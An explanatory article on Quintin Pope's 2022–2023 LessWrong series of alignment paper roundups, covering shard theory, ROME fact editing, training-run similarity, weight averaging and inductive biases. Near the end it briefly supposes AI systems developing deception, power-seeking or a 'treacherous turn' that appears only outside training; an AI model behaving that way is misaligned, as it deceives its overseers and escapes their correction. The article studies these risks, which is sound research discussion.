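# "Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup": Quintin Pope's LessWrong series of 2022–2023

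## What is the series, and why did Pope write it?

*Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup* is a series of five posts that Quintin Pope published on the web forum LessWrong between September 2022 and July 2023. Each post collects machine-learning papers, many of which AI safety researchers might not have seen, with Pope's comments on what they could mean for AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

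In June 2023 Daniel Filan interviewed Pope on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. Filan introduced Pope as a PhD student at Oregon State University who worked with Xiaoli Fern to apply language-processing techniques to taxonomic and metagenomic data. He also called Pope one of the leading researchers behind shard theory, which is the role relevant to the series.

Shard theory is the view that learners acquire many context-triggered values from reinforcement, rather than a single goal of maximising reward. Pope developed it with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the idea with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to meet the friend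 or tell a joke. Such events form a "friendship shard", which influences decisions in similar situations. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects the essays that set out the view, including Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target". The main essay appeared on 4 September 2022, six days before the first roundup.

If values form this way, a system's values depend on how its training unfolds. Pope told AXRP that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, through the same process that forms human ones. He compared the task to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the pixels more exactly than a human copyist can, but the copyist also reproduces things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushwork. Pope was worried about the parts of human values that nobody has thought to measure. His plan works only if brains and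 networks learn in similar enough ways. It also requires that people can find out why training produces one set of behaviours and not another, which is the main subject of the roundups.

### Some terms from training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss on a small batch of data, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. Each step changes the weights w to w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets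 the size of the step.

People want trained models to generalise, which means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 programme for new alignment researchers, uses a well-known example of how this can go wrong. An agent learns to play a video game in which a coin always sits at the end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn exactly the same reward in training. If the coin is then moved, the agent faces an input that is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data. The two rules now lead to different places, and the training data doesn't determine which one the agent learned.

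Inductive bias is whatever inclines a training process towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Pope made it the subject of the fourth roundup because it determines how a model behaves beyond its training data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely discussed example, which is that networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions.

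Path dependence is the degree to which early or accidental events in training determine the final network. Suppose ten runs of the coin game differ only in the order of the levels. Path dependence is low if all ten agents end up chasing the coin, and high if six chase the coin and four run to the end of the level. This matters in practice for alignment because people can supervise a weak system more easily than a strong one. Pope wanted to know whether behaviour instilled early would last.

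### The five posts

| Post | Date | Theme | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 September 2022 | No set theme; mostly path dependence and the order in which networks learn features | 10 |
| Week 2 | 19 September 2022 | Structure and redundancy of trained networks; averaging the weights of two networks | 10 |
| QAPR 3 | 28 September 2022 | Using interpretability tools to guide training | 9 |
| QAPR 4 | 10 October 2022 | Inductive biases of SGD | 16 |
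| QAPR 5 | 23 July 2023 | Grokking, or generalisation that arrives long after a network has memorised its training data | 7 |

Pope planned a weekly series and spent little effort on summaries. A typical entry has a link, the paper's abstract and a few sentences or paragraphs under the label "My opinion". He mainly wanted to make readers aware of existing research that might help their own, rather than teach them its contents. In *Quintin's alignment papers roundup week 2*, Pope conceded that the first post's focus had come about "more or less by accident", and from then on he chose a theme for each post.

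The obvious comparison is the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Rohin Shah started in 2018 and which had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. Shah and a few other contributors wrote their own summaries, which were detailed enough that most readers could skip the original, and in 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took about 15 hours. Pope's format took much less work, but readers had to rely on the abstracts. Researchers write abstracts to present their own results well, so the critical assessment in each entry had to come from the opinion below the abstract.

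Pope was looking for neglected work, whatever its age. The second post includes *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, from 2016, and the third, *QAPR 3: interpretability-guided training of neural nets*, includes *Right for the Right Reasons*, from 2017. Pope ends the third post by expressing surprise that such a large field came up so rarely in alignment circles.

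Pope did not keep to the weekly schedule. Pope said the fourth post was late because new papers on SGD's biases kept turning up, and the series then stopped for more than nine months. Pope spent part of that time writing the essays that many readers know Pope for, including a long reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Support from Cavendish Labs and a Lightspeed grant paid for the restart in July 2023. Pope promised at least two more roundups by the end of that summer, the first on steering a network's internal computations while it runs, but neither appeared. In May 2026, Pope's profile on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, still showed QAPR 5 as the last roundup, with one later post above it.

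Readers liked the series but didn't argue about it much. Pope's list of posts shows 120 points (readers' votes) for the first roundup, 114 for the last, and between 58 and 67 for the three in the middle, which drew two comments each. The main shard theory essay had 255 points and 67 comments. A reading list gives people less to dispute than an essay does, so the small number of comments is weak evidence about how many readers went on to read the papers. Some clearly did, since one reader answered the first post with three more papers and ready-written notes on each, another commented on several of the listed papers, and under QAPR 5 a commenter defended their own paper, which Pope had called dubious.

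### One entry in full: editing facts in GPT

The first roundup began with its least obscure paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In it, Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and then tried to change that fact. Their editing method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

GPT models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately.

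To find the fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the experimenters record every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the model will likely get the answer wrong.
3. In the third run they keep the noise but put one recorded vector back in its place. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information that mattered.

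Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Blocking the MLPs there also removed the effect of restoring the lowest layers. The team therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector for the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies this output to where the model makes its prediction.

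The edit turns this picture into algebra. Treat the second weight matrix of one MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value (facts about the subject) when multiplied by a key (the subject). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method needs a key k, which it gets by averaging the MLP's internal activity on "Space Needle" over a set of random preceding texts. It also needs a value v. A search by gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's output, with a penalty for disturbing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

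W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying W′ by k cancels the old output Wk and leaves exactly v. The matrix C summarises which keys turn up in ordinary text (the team estimated it from Wikipedia). Including it makes this the change that disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by total squared error. The update is called "rank one" because the added term is a column times a row. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 99.6%. On a harder set of invented facts, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts and left neighbouring facts unchanged, while rival methods did only one or the other.

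Pope thought that many people who knew the paper underrated it. The researchers guessed the mathematical form in which the layers store information, derived a closed-form edit from that guess, and showed that the edit held across many contexts. Pope thought this went far beyond perturbing a network and watching the output change. His praise is fair, with the small correction that only the insertion is closed-form; finding v still takes a search.

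A commenter agreed that everyone should read the paper but thought the popular account of it was exaggerated. The commenter said the edits probably would not carry over to synonyms, and that editing a single layer seemed like the wrong method because causal tracing had shown facts spread over several consecutive layers. Pope conceded some of the criticism of the method but maintained that the edit, though not that useful in itself, mattered as a check on the paper's interpretation of the MLP layers.

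The commenter was largely right about the edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a write-up by Thibodeau that the comment had promised, reports tests mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model writes as if the tower were there, provided the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". But when asked about famous sights in Rome it mentions the Colosseum, and when asked about Paris it still places the tower there. An edit to where "cheese" comes from didn't affect "fromage" but did affect some named cheeses, with no clear logic. Thibodeau also noted that ROME could make only about ten edits before the model degraded, whereas the follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over five or six layers and can make thousands. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced at least some of the damage, the single edits that wrecked a model, to irregularities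 in the original code, and no longer saw such collapses after fixing it.

None of that addresses Pope's fallback position, that a working edit confirms the account of where and how the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (January 2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already reproduce correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. If editing succeeds because it reaches the place where the fact is stored, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Edits succeeded more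 than 96% of the time at every layer they tried except the last, including layers far from where tracing had placed the fact.

Meng's team had partly allowed for this by conjecturing that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. But edits also worked outside the middle, at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Hase and colleagues did find some relation between tracing results and editing success in one variant of the task, where the edit restores the true answer from a noised subject. This variant closely copies the tracing procedure. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

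So a successful edit is poor evidence that the model had kept the fact in the edited layer. It is somewhat better evidence for the key-value reading, but still limited. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model of a different design, starts by observing that any linear transformation can act as an associative memory. If so, writing a new pair into a matrix shows that the matrix can hold one, but not what training had stored there. The tracing and blocking experiments are better support for Meng's account because they do not depend on editing. Pope used the account again in the second roundup, nine days later, to suggest why deleting a transformer's later layers does less harm than deleting early ones.

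Researchers still build on ROME. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) treats editing early MLP layers as the mainstream approach. *Moir* (2026) uses causal tracing to choose a block of six layers to edit, but warns that the weights there do not hold facts in isolation and that an edit can damage other abilities. ROME's precise account of where factual recall happens has held up less well. *SCAN* (2026) found two peaks of activity for factual recall in newer models, one in shallow layers and one spanning the middle to deep layers. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it arrived at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

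## Do separate training runs produce the same network?

A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Two runs with different seeds almost always end with very different weights. Most of the papers in Pope's first two roundups are relevant to whether the resulting networks also behave differently. If they do, a training process that produced a well-behaved system once could produce a badly behaved one the next time.

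### The order of learning

Early in training, chance seems to matter little. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared neural networks with linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight, add up the results and check whether the total passes a threshold. Let Y be the right label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F;Y) measures how much F reveals about Y, and I(F;Y|L) measures how much F adds for someone who already knows L. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is then

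μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

On one task built from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels (μ as a share of I(F;Y)) when the network first matched its performance. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31%. The network went on to learn more complicated rules, but μ stayed roughly level even after the network fitted every training example, so the network had kept what it learned first.

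Networks also tend to learn the same examples first. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the photo collection ImageNet. At each stage of training, either nearly all the copies classified a given image correctly or nearly all got it wrong. Stronger architectures first learned the images that weaker ones could learn, then learned others. This order depends on both the data and the method. AdaBoost, a method that doesn't use neural networks, learned the same data in a different order, and networks no longer shared an order when trained on specially constructed images or shuffled labels. On unfamiliar images, the 27 copies still agreed more often than chance, but they agreed less the further the images were from the training data, which is a concern for alignment because unfamiliar cases matter most there.

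Pope added a language study because the others were mostly about images. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested small language models on 67 points of English grammar, using 1,000 pairs of right and wrong sentences for each. When two sizes of GPT-2 reached the same overall performance, their scores across the 67 points correlated above 0.9. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, but the effect of the text shrank as training went on. Early on, all the models relied mostly on which words were nearby and hardly used word order. The correlation between the models' scores and how hard people found each point levelled off below 0.5, which is less encouraging for Pope's hope that networks and brains learn alike.

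### Gradient starvation

The features a network learns first may also stop it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", and *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which Pope included in the first roundup, develops the theory.

The effect comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Its slope with respect to the network's score for that answer has size 1 − p, which measures how strongly the example affects the weight update. That size falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

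If a network is trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position, it can reach nearly zero loss without learning chess. At first, the network gives the best move a low probability p, and each position changes all the weights that could help raise p, including those that might come to represent strategy. But the arrow is much easier to learn, so the weights that detect it grow fastest. Soon the arrow alone brings p to 0.99, where the training signal from each position is a fiftieth as strong as it was at p = 0.5. The weights for strategy depend on the same signal, so they almost stop changing.

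In the formal version, s measures how strong a feature is in the training data, and z* is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

The proof covers two coupled features, two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Experiments on ordinary networks show a similar pattern. A ResNet-50 trained to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photos averaged 94.6% accuracy, but only 40.4% on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training photos. It had apparently used gender as a shortcut. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores to keep the network from becoming too confident, so that examples continue to influence training. A version tuned separately for each hair colour raised accuracy on blond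 men to 83.2%, but average accuracy fell to 91.6%.

Pope thought this might answer whether values instilled early will last, since starvation is a concrete way for early features to persist. Pope also thought it suggested a fair degree of path dependence, which would make guidance early in training especially valuable.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Starvation lasts only while the early feature keeps giving right answers. If later books contain arrows that point to bad moves, p falls on those positions and training pushes the network towards strategy again. Likewise, an early value would be protected only while acting on it kept the loss low. The theorem doesn't establish path dependence either. In its simplified setting the loss has a single minimum, so training that runs to completion ends at the same place whatever the network learned first. The data determine which feature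 is starved, so a new seed wouldn't change the result. Real networks have many minima, and real training usually stops before it settles completely, so path dependence is still possible, but showing it requires comparing actual runs.

### Redundancy in trained networks

The second roundup turned to the structure of finished networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks in which each block adds its output to its input:

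yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

Information can pass through each block of a residual network or around it, so n blocks create 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a single block from a trained 110-layer network (54 blocks) barely changed its error, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the error rose modestly. Deleting any layer from VGG, an older design without these bypasses, reduced its accuracy to chance. Shuffling more of the residual network's blocks increased its error only gradually.

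Most paths in this network go through about 27 blocks, but the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. Nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths. To check that the long paths were unnecessary, the team trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch. Its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

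Transformers have the same bypasses. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* reports that researchers could remove up to 40% of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models from the late 2010s, while keeping up to 98% of their performance. The lower layers mattered most. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* reports that BERT's layers tend to commute, meaning that swapping them changes relatively little, and attributes this mainly to the bypasses. Pope concluded that neural networks are redundant by default and that transformers resemble ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are combined. Pope also thought this counted against a version of the simplicity bias, the idea that training finds the most compact program that fits the data.

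### Averaging two networks

Redundancy within one network doesn't show that two networks are alike. A more direct test is to average their weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained networks, a mixture has weights αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the most by which a mixture does worse than the two losses averaged in the same proportions:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1−α)L(θ₂)].

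Two networks have linear mode connectivity if B is about zero, which means that every weighted average of their weights also performs well. People often describe such networks as lying in the same basin, a single region of low loss.

Networks from separate runs usually fail this test, but possibly for a trivial reason. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks could compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them would then mix unrelated neurons. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that if the network is wide enough, the neurons of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them.

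Trying every order of a network's neurons was infeasible, so much of the early evidence was indirect. Loss barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network looked much like those between networks from separate runs. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) then introduced fast ways to find good reorderings, such as pairing neurons with similar weights. These methods removed the barrier between two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained on ImageNet. The paper also constructed solutions that no reordering could connect, which suggests that connectivity comes from how SGD trains networks and not from the architecture alone.

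Pope preferred Entezari's measurements to the conjecture itself. Before any reordering, the barrier for a network with one hidden layer was 0.02 on handwritten digits and 0.80 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. Adding layers also raised the barrier. As width increased, the barrier rose, peaked at about the size needed to fit the training data, and then fell, but in deep networks it stayed high at every width tested. Pope's summary, that the barrier falls with width, is therefore only partly right. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (2025), Zhan, Li and Wu found a similarly uneven effect of width in two-layer networks, even after reordering.

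In Pope's explanation, each network passes information from input to output in its own code. A wide network has enough capacity to carry two codes without much interference, but a hard task uses up the spare capacity. Pope therefore found the conjecture plausible for wide image models trained on little data, but doubted that it would hold for large language models.

Pope's doubt about reordering neurons has held up. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that reordering removed the barrier between wide, fully connected networks but not between narrower ones. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews further failures in deep networks and on harder datasets. Pope had also suspected that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, might cause trouble. In the 2025 paper's experiments, the average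 barrier between two ordinary ResNet-18 networks was 0.38 with SGD and 1.37 with Adam.

But transformers have other symmetries. For example, rotating all of a transformer's internal vectors and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) combines such rotations with reorderings of neurons and attention heads. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) used a wider set of transformations and adjusted both networks by gradient descent to lower the loss on the line between them. The barrier was close to zero for language models with 160 million weights and small for models with billions. Similarly, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) says that linear connectivity usually fails between raw weights but often appears once researchers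 account for symmetries. So Pope was right that reordering neurons would not be enough, but the broader doubt that separately trained language models would connect at all now looks mistaken, at least up to a few billion weights.

Even so, a connection between two networks is weak evidence that they behave alike. Pope noticed that Entezari's theorem applies to networks with random weights, which connect despite having learned nothing. Connected networks can also generalise differently. Another paper in the second roundup, *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that combining several connected networks made predictions more robust, which would be hard to explain if they all computed the same function. The evidence for the original conjecture also mostly concerns pairs. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*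 (2024), it shows that reordering can align any two networks, but not that one reordering of a network will align it with all the others at once.

### Similar features, different generalisation

Model stitching gives better evidence of similarity. Researchers take the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freeze both, and train a small layer to join them. If the combined network works well, the first network's features contain the information the second uses, in a form the small layer can convert. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) found that good networks of the same architecture could be stitched without a drop in performance, even when one had been trained on labelled images and the other without labels. Pope read this as evidence that different networks learn much the same features, and later cited it in arguing against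 Yudkowsky.

The strongest evidence that separate runs differ comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

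Language models show a similar pattern to the coin game. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuned text classifiers fell into separate clusters. Classifiers within a cluster were linearly connected, but large barriers separated some clusters from others. On the sentence task, one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while another used rules of thumb about syntax. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that sorting the 100 BERTs by how well they generalised gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by connectivity.

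Juneja's team hadn't tried reordering the neurons, but Pope expected the basins to stay separate even if they did. That seems likely, because copies that start from the same pretrained weights also start with their neurons in the same order. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, treats merging such copies separately from merging networks with different initial weights. Because of this difference, Li and Shen's success with independently trained models doesn't show that fine-tuned copies will share a strategy.

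The stitching and BERT results can both be right. Every copy of BERT may carry information about word order in its lower layers, while the upper layers differ in whether they use it. Stitching would then find similar features, because it tests what information is available, usually on familiar data. The BERT result is more worrying for alignment, because a model that has the right concept available may still act on a different one.

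Pope concluded that test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data can't reveal such differences. With only the standard test, McCoy's team would have thought their 100 models were nearly identical. But runs sometimes differ even on data similar to their training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. After correcting for chance in the selection of test examples, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

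Pope ended the second roundup by warning that results from toy settings often don't carry over to realistic ones. Studies of weight averaging tend to use very wide networks, trained briefly on easy images. Those conditions suit the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical approximation that shows which functions a network learns easily from its current weights. The NTK describes training less well for larger models on harder problems. Pope hoped that leaving the conditions where the NTK works well was the only big change between toy networks and systems like GPT-3, but expected another once an AI could deliberately refine its own concepts.

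The warning applies both to results Pope liked and to those Pope doubted. The gradient starvation theorem assumes the NTK regime, so it only weakly supports claims about how a large language model would keep its early values. Some findings from image models did carry over to language models, which also learn in a consistent order. Linear connectivity between fine-tuned copies carried over less well. Juneja and colleagues found barriers between text classifiers, although earlier work on images had led researchers to expect none.

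## What makes training choose one solution, and can people change the choice?

The 100 copies of BERT showed that the training data don't fully determine which solution a network learns, so something else must also influence the choice. That could be the architecture, if most networks that fit the data behave alike, or SGD, if it tends to reach unusual ones. Pope noticed in the first roundup that two papers reached opposite conclusions about this.

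### Typical or unusual networks?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether SGD produces the same networks as random sampling, which means repeatedly setting a network's weights at random and keeping only the networks that label every training example correctly. The team trained between 10,000 and a million networks at a time on two-way classification tasks and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set came up. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The team concluded that networks generalise mainly because simple, accurate functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones do, and that SGD adds only second-order effects.

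Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, reached a different conclusion about networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They calculated that the typical network that fits the data sits in a sharp, isolated minimum and generalises poorly. Much rarer solutions lie in wide regions full of other solutions, and these generalise well. Efficient training methods found the rare ones. Pope took this to mean that SGD has an extremely strong inductive bias, whereas Mingard's team had argued that it has little. (Mingard's team did find a strong bias, but in the architecture.)

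The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly give each test accuracy. For the simplest of their three architectures, the table shows the most common test accuracy among such networks ("random") next to the accuracy gradient descent reached.

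| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 training images, gradient descent finds networks that beat the typical one by 30 points on digits and 27 on clothing. With 600 images, its advantage falls to 13.5 and 9 points. The trend has exceptions, such as a deeper network on digits, where the gap grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The networks also had at most about 152,000 weights, all binary, so the result is weak evidence about how much SGD contributes in a language model. If the trend does continue, people who want a different outcome should change the architecture or the data before the optimiser.

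### Which functions are easy to learn?

The fourth roundup began with the neural tangent kernel, which gives a more detailed picture of what a network learns easily. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and ∇f(x) for the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. The kernel compares two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

A small training step on x′ changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′), so the kernel describes how learning one example affects the answers to others. The kernel's eigenfunctions split the network's error into independent patterns, each with its own learning speed λ. If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is squared error, a fraction e^(−λt) of the error in each pattern remains after time t. At t = 5, 0.7% remains for a pattern with λ = 1, compared with 95% for a pattern with λ = 0.01.

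Neural networks usually learn patterns faster when those patterns vary slowly from one input to the next, a tendency called spectral bias. A network picks up a broad trend early and takes much longer to learn a rule whose answer flips with every small change in the input.

People can change this bias. In one paper in the roundup, replacing ReLU, a function that neurons commonly apply to their total input, with a triangular "Hat" function removed the spectral bias and made training faster on some problems. In another, changing the loss strengthened, weakened or reversed the bias. Pope was surprised that networks worked so well without the bias, and wanted someone to repeat the test on a language model at least as large as BERT.

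The kernel stays fixed only in infinitely wide networks, which never learn new features. In real networks it changes during training and comes to favour functions that match the labels. Pope inferred that networks learn some of their inductive biases from data, as children do when they learn to rely more on shape to recognise objects. The kernel at any one moment also does not capture effects that build up over many training steps. With more data, real networks can improve faster than their kernels predict.

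But Pope's main reservation was that, although functions are easy to rank by frequency, nobody knew how to rank them by how far they incline a network towards liking geese, let alone towards deception or power-seeking. Pope thought the best place to look for such a ranking was the kernels of pretrained language models, because pretraining has probably made meaningful behaviours easier to learn. Rough estimates might be enough, since a kernel can rank tasks by difficulty even when it predicts performance badly. Pope had found no paper that attempted this. Pope's later argument that a treacherous turn would be a high-frequency behaviour is one attempt to connect frequency to behaviours of this kind.

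### Flat minima

Much of the remaining research in the fourth roundup concerned SGD's preference for flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. One reason flatness might help is that the best weights for new data are probably close, but not identical, to the best weights for the training data. In a valley with curvature a, missing the bottom by a distance d raises the loss by about ad²/2, so for the same miss, four times the curvature means four times the increase.

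Flat minima also take up more room. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. Random sampling would therefore favour flat minima too, so SGD ending up in one doesn't prove that SGD was responsible.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, identified a contribution that does come from gradient descent, and it needs no randomness. With step size h, gradient descent jumps from weights θ to θ − h∇L. Compare this with smooth descent, which adjusts its direction continuously. After time h, smooth descent on L arrives at

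θ − h∇L + (h²/4)∇|∇L|²,

ignoring terms in h³ and above. The last term is there because the slope changes along the way, and a jump misses it. To describe the jumps, we need a slightly different loss, L + hM, on which smooth descent lands where the jump does. The extra loss adds −h²∇M to the smooth path, and this has to cancel the last term above. So M = |∇L|²/4, and gradient descent behaves approximately like smooth descent on

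L + (h/4)|∇L|².

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same formula. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), each SGD step has a penalty of this form on the slope of its own batch's loss.

For a single weight with L = aθ²/2, the slope is aθ, so the modified loss is (a + ha²/2)θ²/2. With h = 0.1, the penalty raises the effective curvature by 5% in a shallow valley, from 1 to about 1.05, and by 20% in a steep one, from 4 to about 4.8, which makes steep regions less attractive. (These are first-order values; the exact curvatures are 1.054 and 5.11.) The penalty disappears at the bottom of either valley, where the slope is zero, so it can't make one perfect solution better than another, but it can change which one the network reaches. In Barrett and Dherin's experiments, the networks ended up in flatter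 minima.

Pope thought the brain probably shares this bias, because neurons are unlikely to make optimal updates and the brain learns noisily, from one experience at a time. Its learning should therefore also drift towards flat regions. Pope added that people, like networks, seem to prefer smooth functions, since most small changes to what we see or hear barely affect how we process it. Pope therefore considered it more likely that humans and AIs have similar inductive biases.

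This is reasoning by analogy, and a later result weakens it. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same analysis to Adam, which also takes imperfect steps. Depending on its settings and the stage of training, Adam either penalises large gradients (measured in a different way) or, more typically, hinders their reduction. Whether imperfect steps favour or oppose flatness therefore depends on the update rule, and Pope offered no evidence about the brain's update rule.

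### A simple rule plus memorised exceptions

A preference for simple functions can also produce bad solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, the last paper in the fourth roundup, describes artificial datasets in which several features predict the label and some are simpler than others. Suppose a straight line classifies 90% of the examples correctly and a zigzag does so for all of them. Networks can learn the straight line, memorise the exceptions and ignore the zigzag. The easier feature gives some wrong answers here, unlike in gradient starvation.

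To see whether longer training would fix this, Pope ran it for 2.5 million steps with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network never switched to the better feature. This was an informal check that Pope mentioned in a parenthesis, but it supports the larger point that training doesn't favor the shortest program, since a long list of exceptions would take more space to write down than the zigzag. The result is also a poor sign for alignment, because a system could behave perfectly in training by using a crude rule and a list of exceptions, and only the crude rule would apply to new situations.

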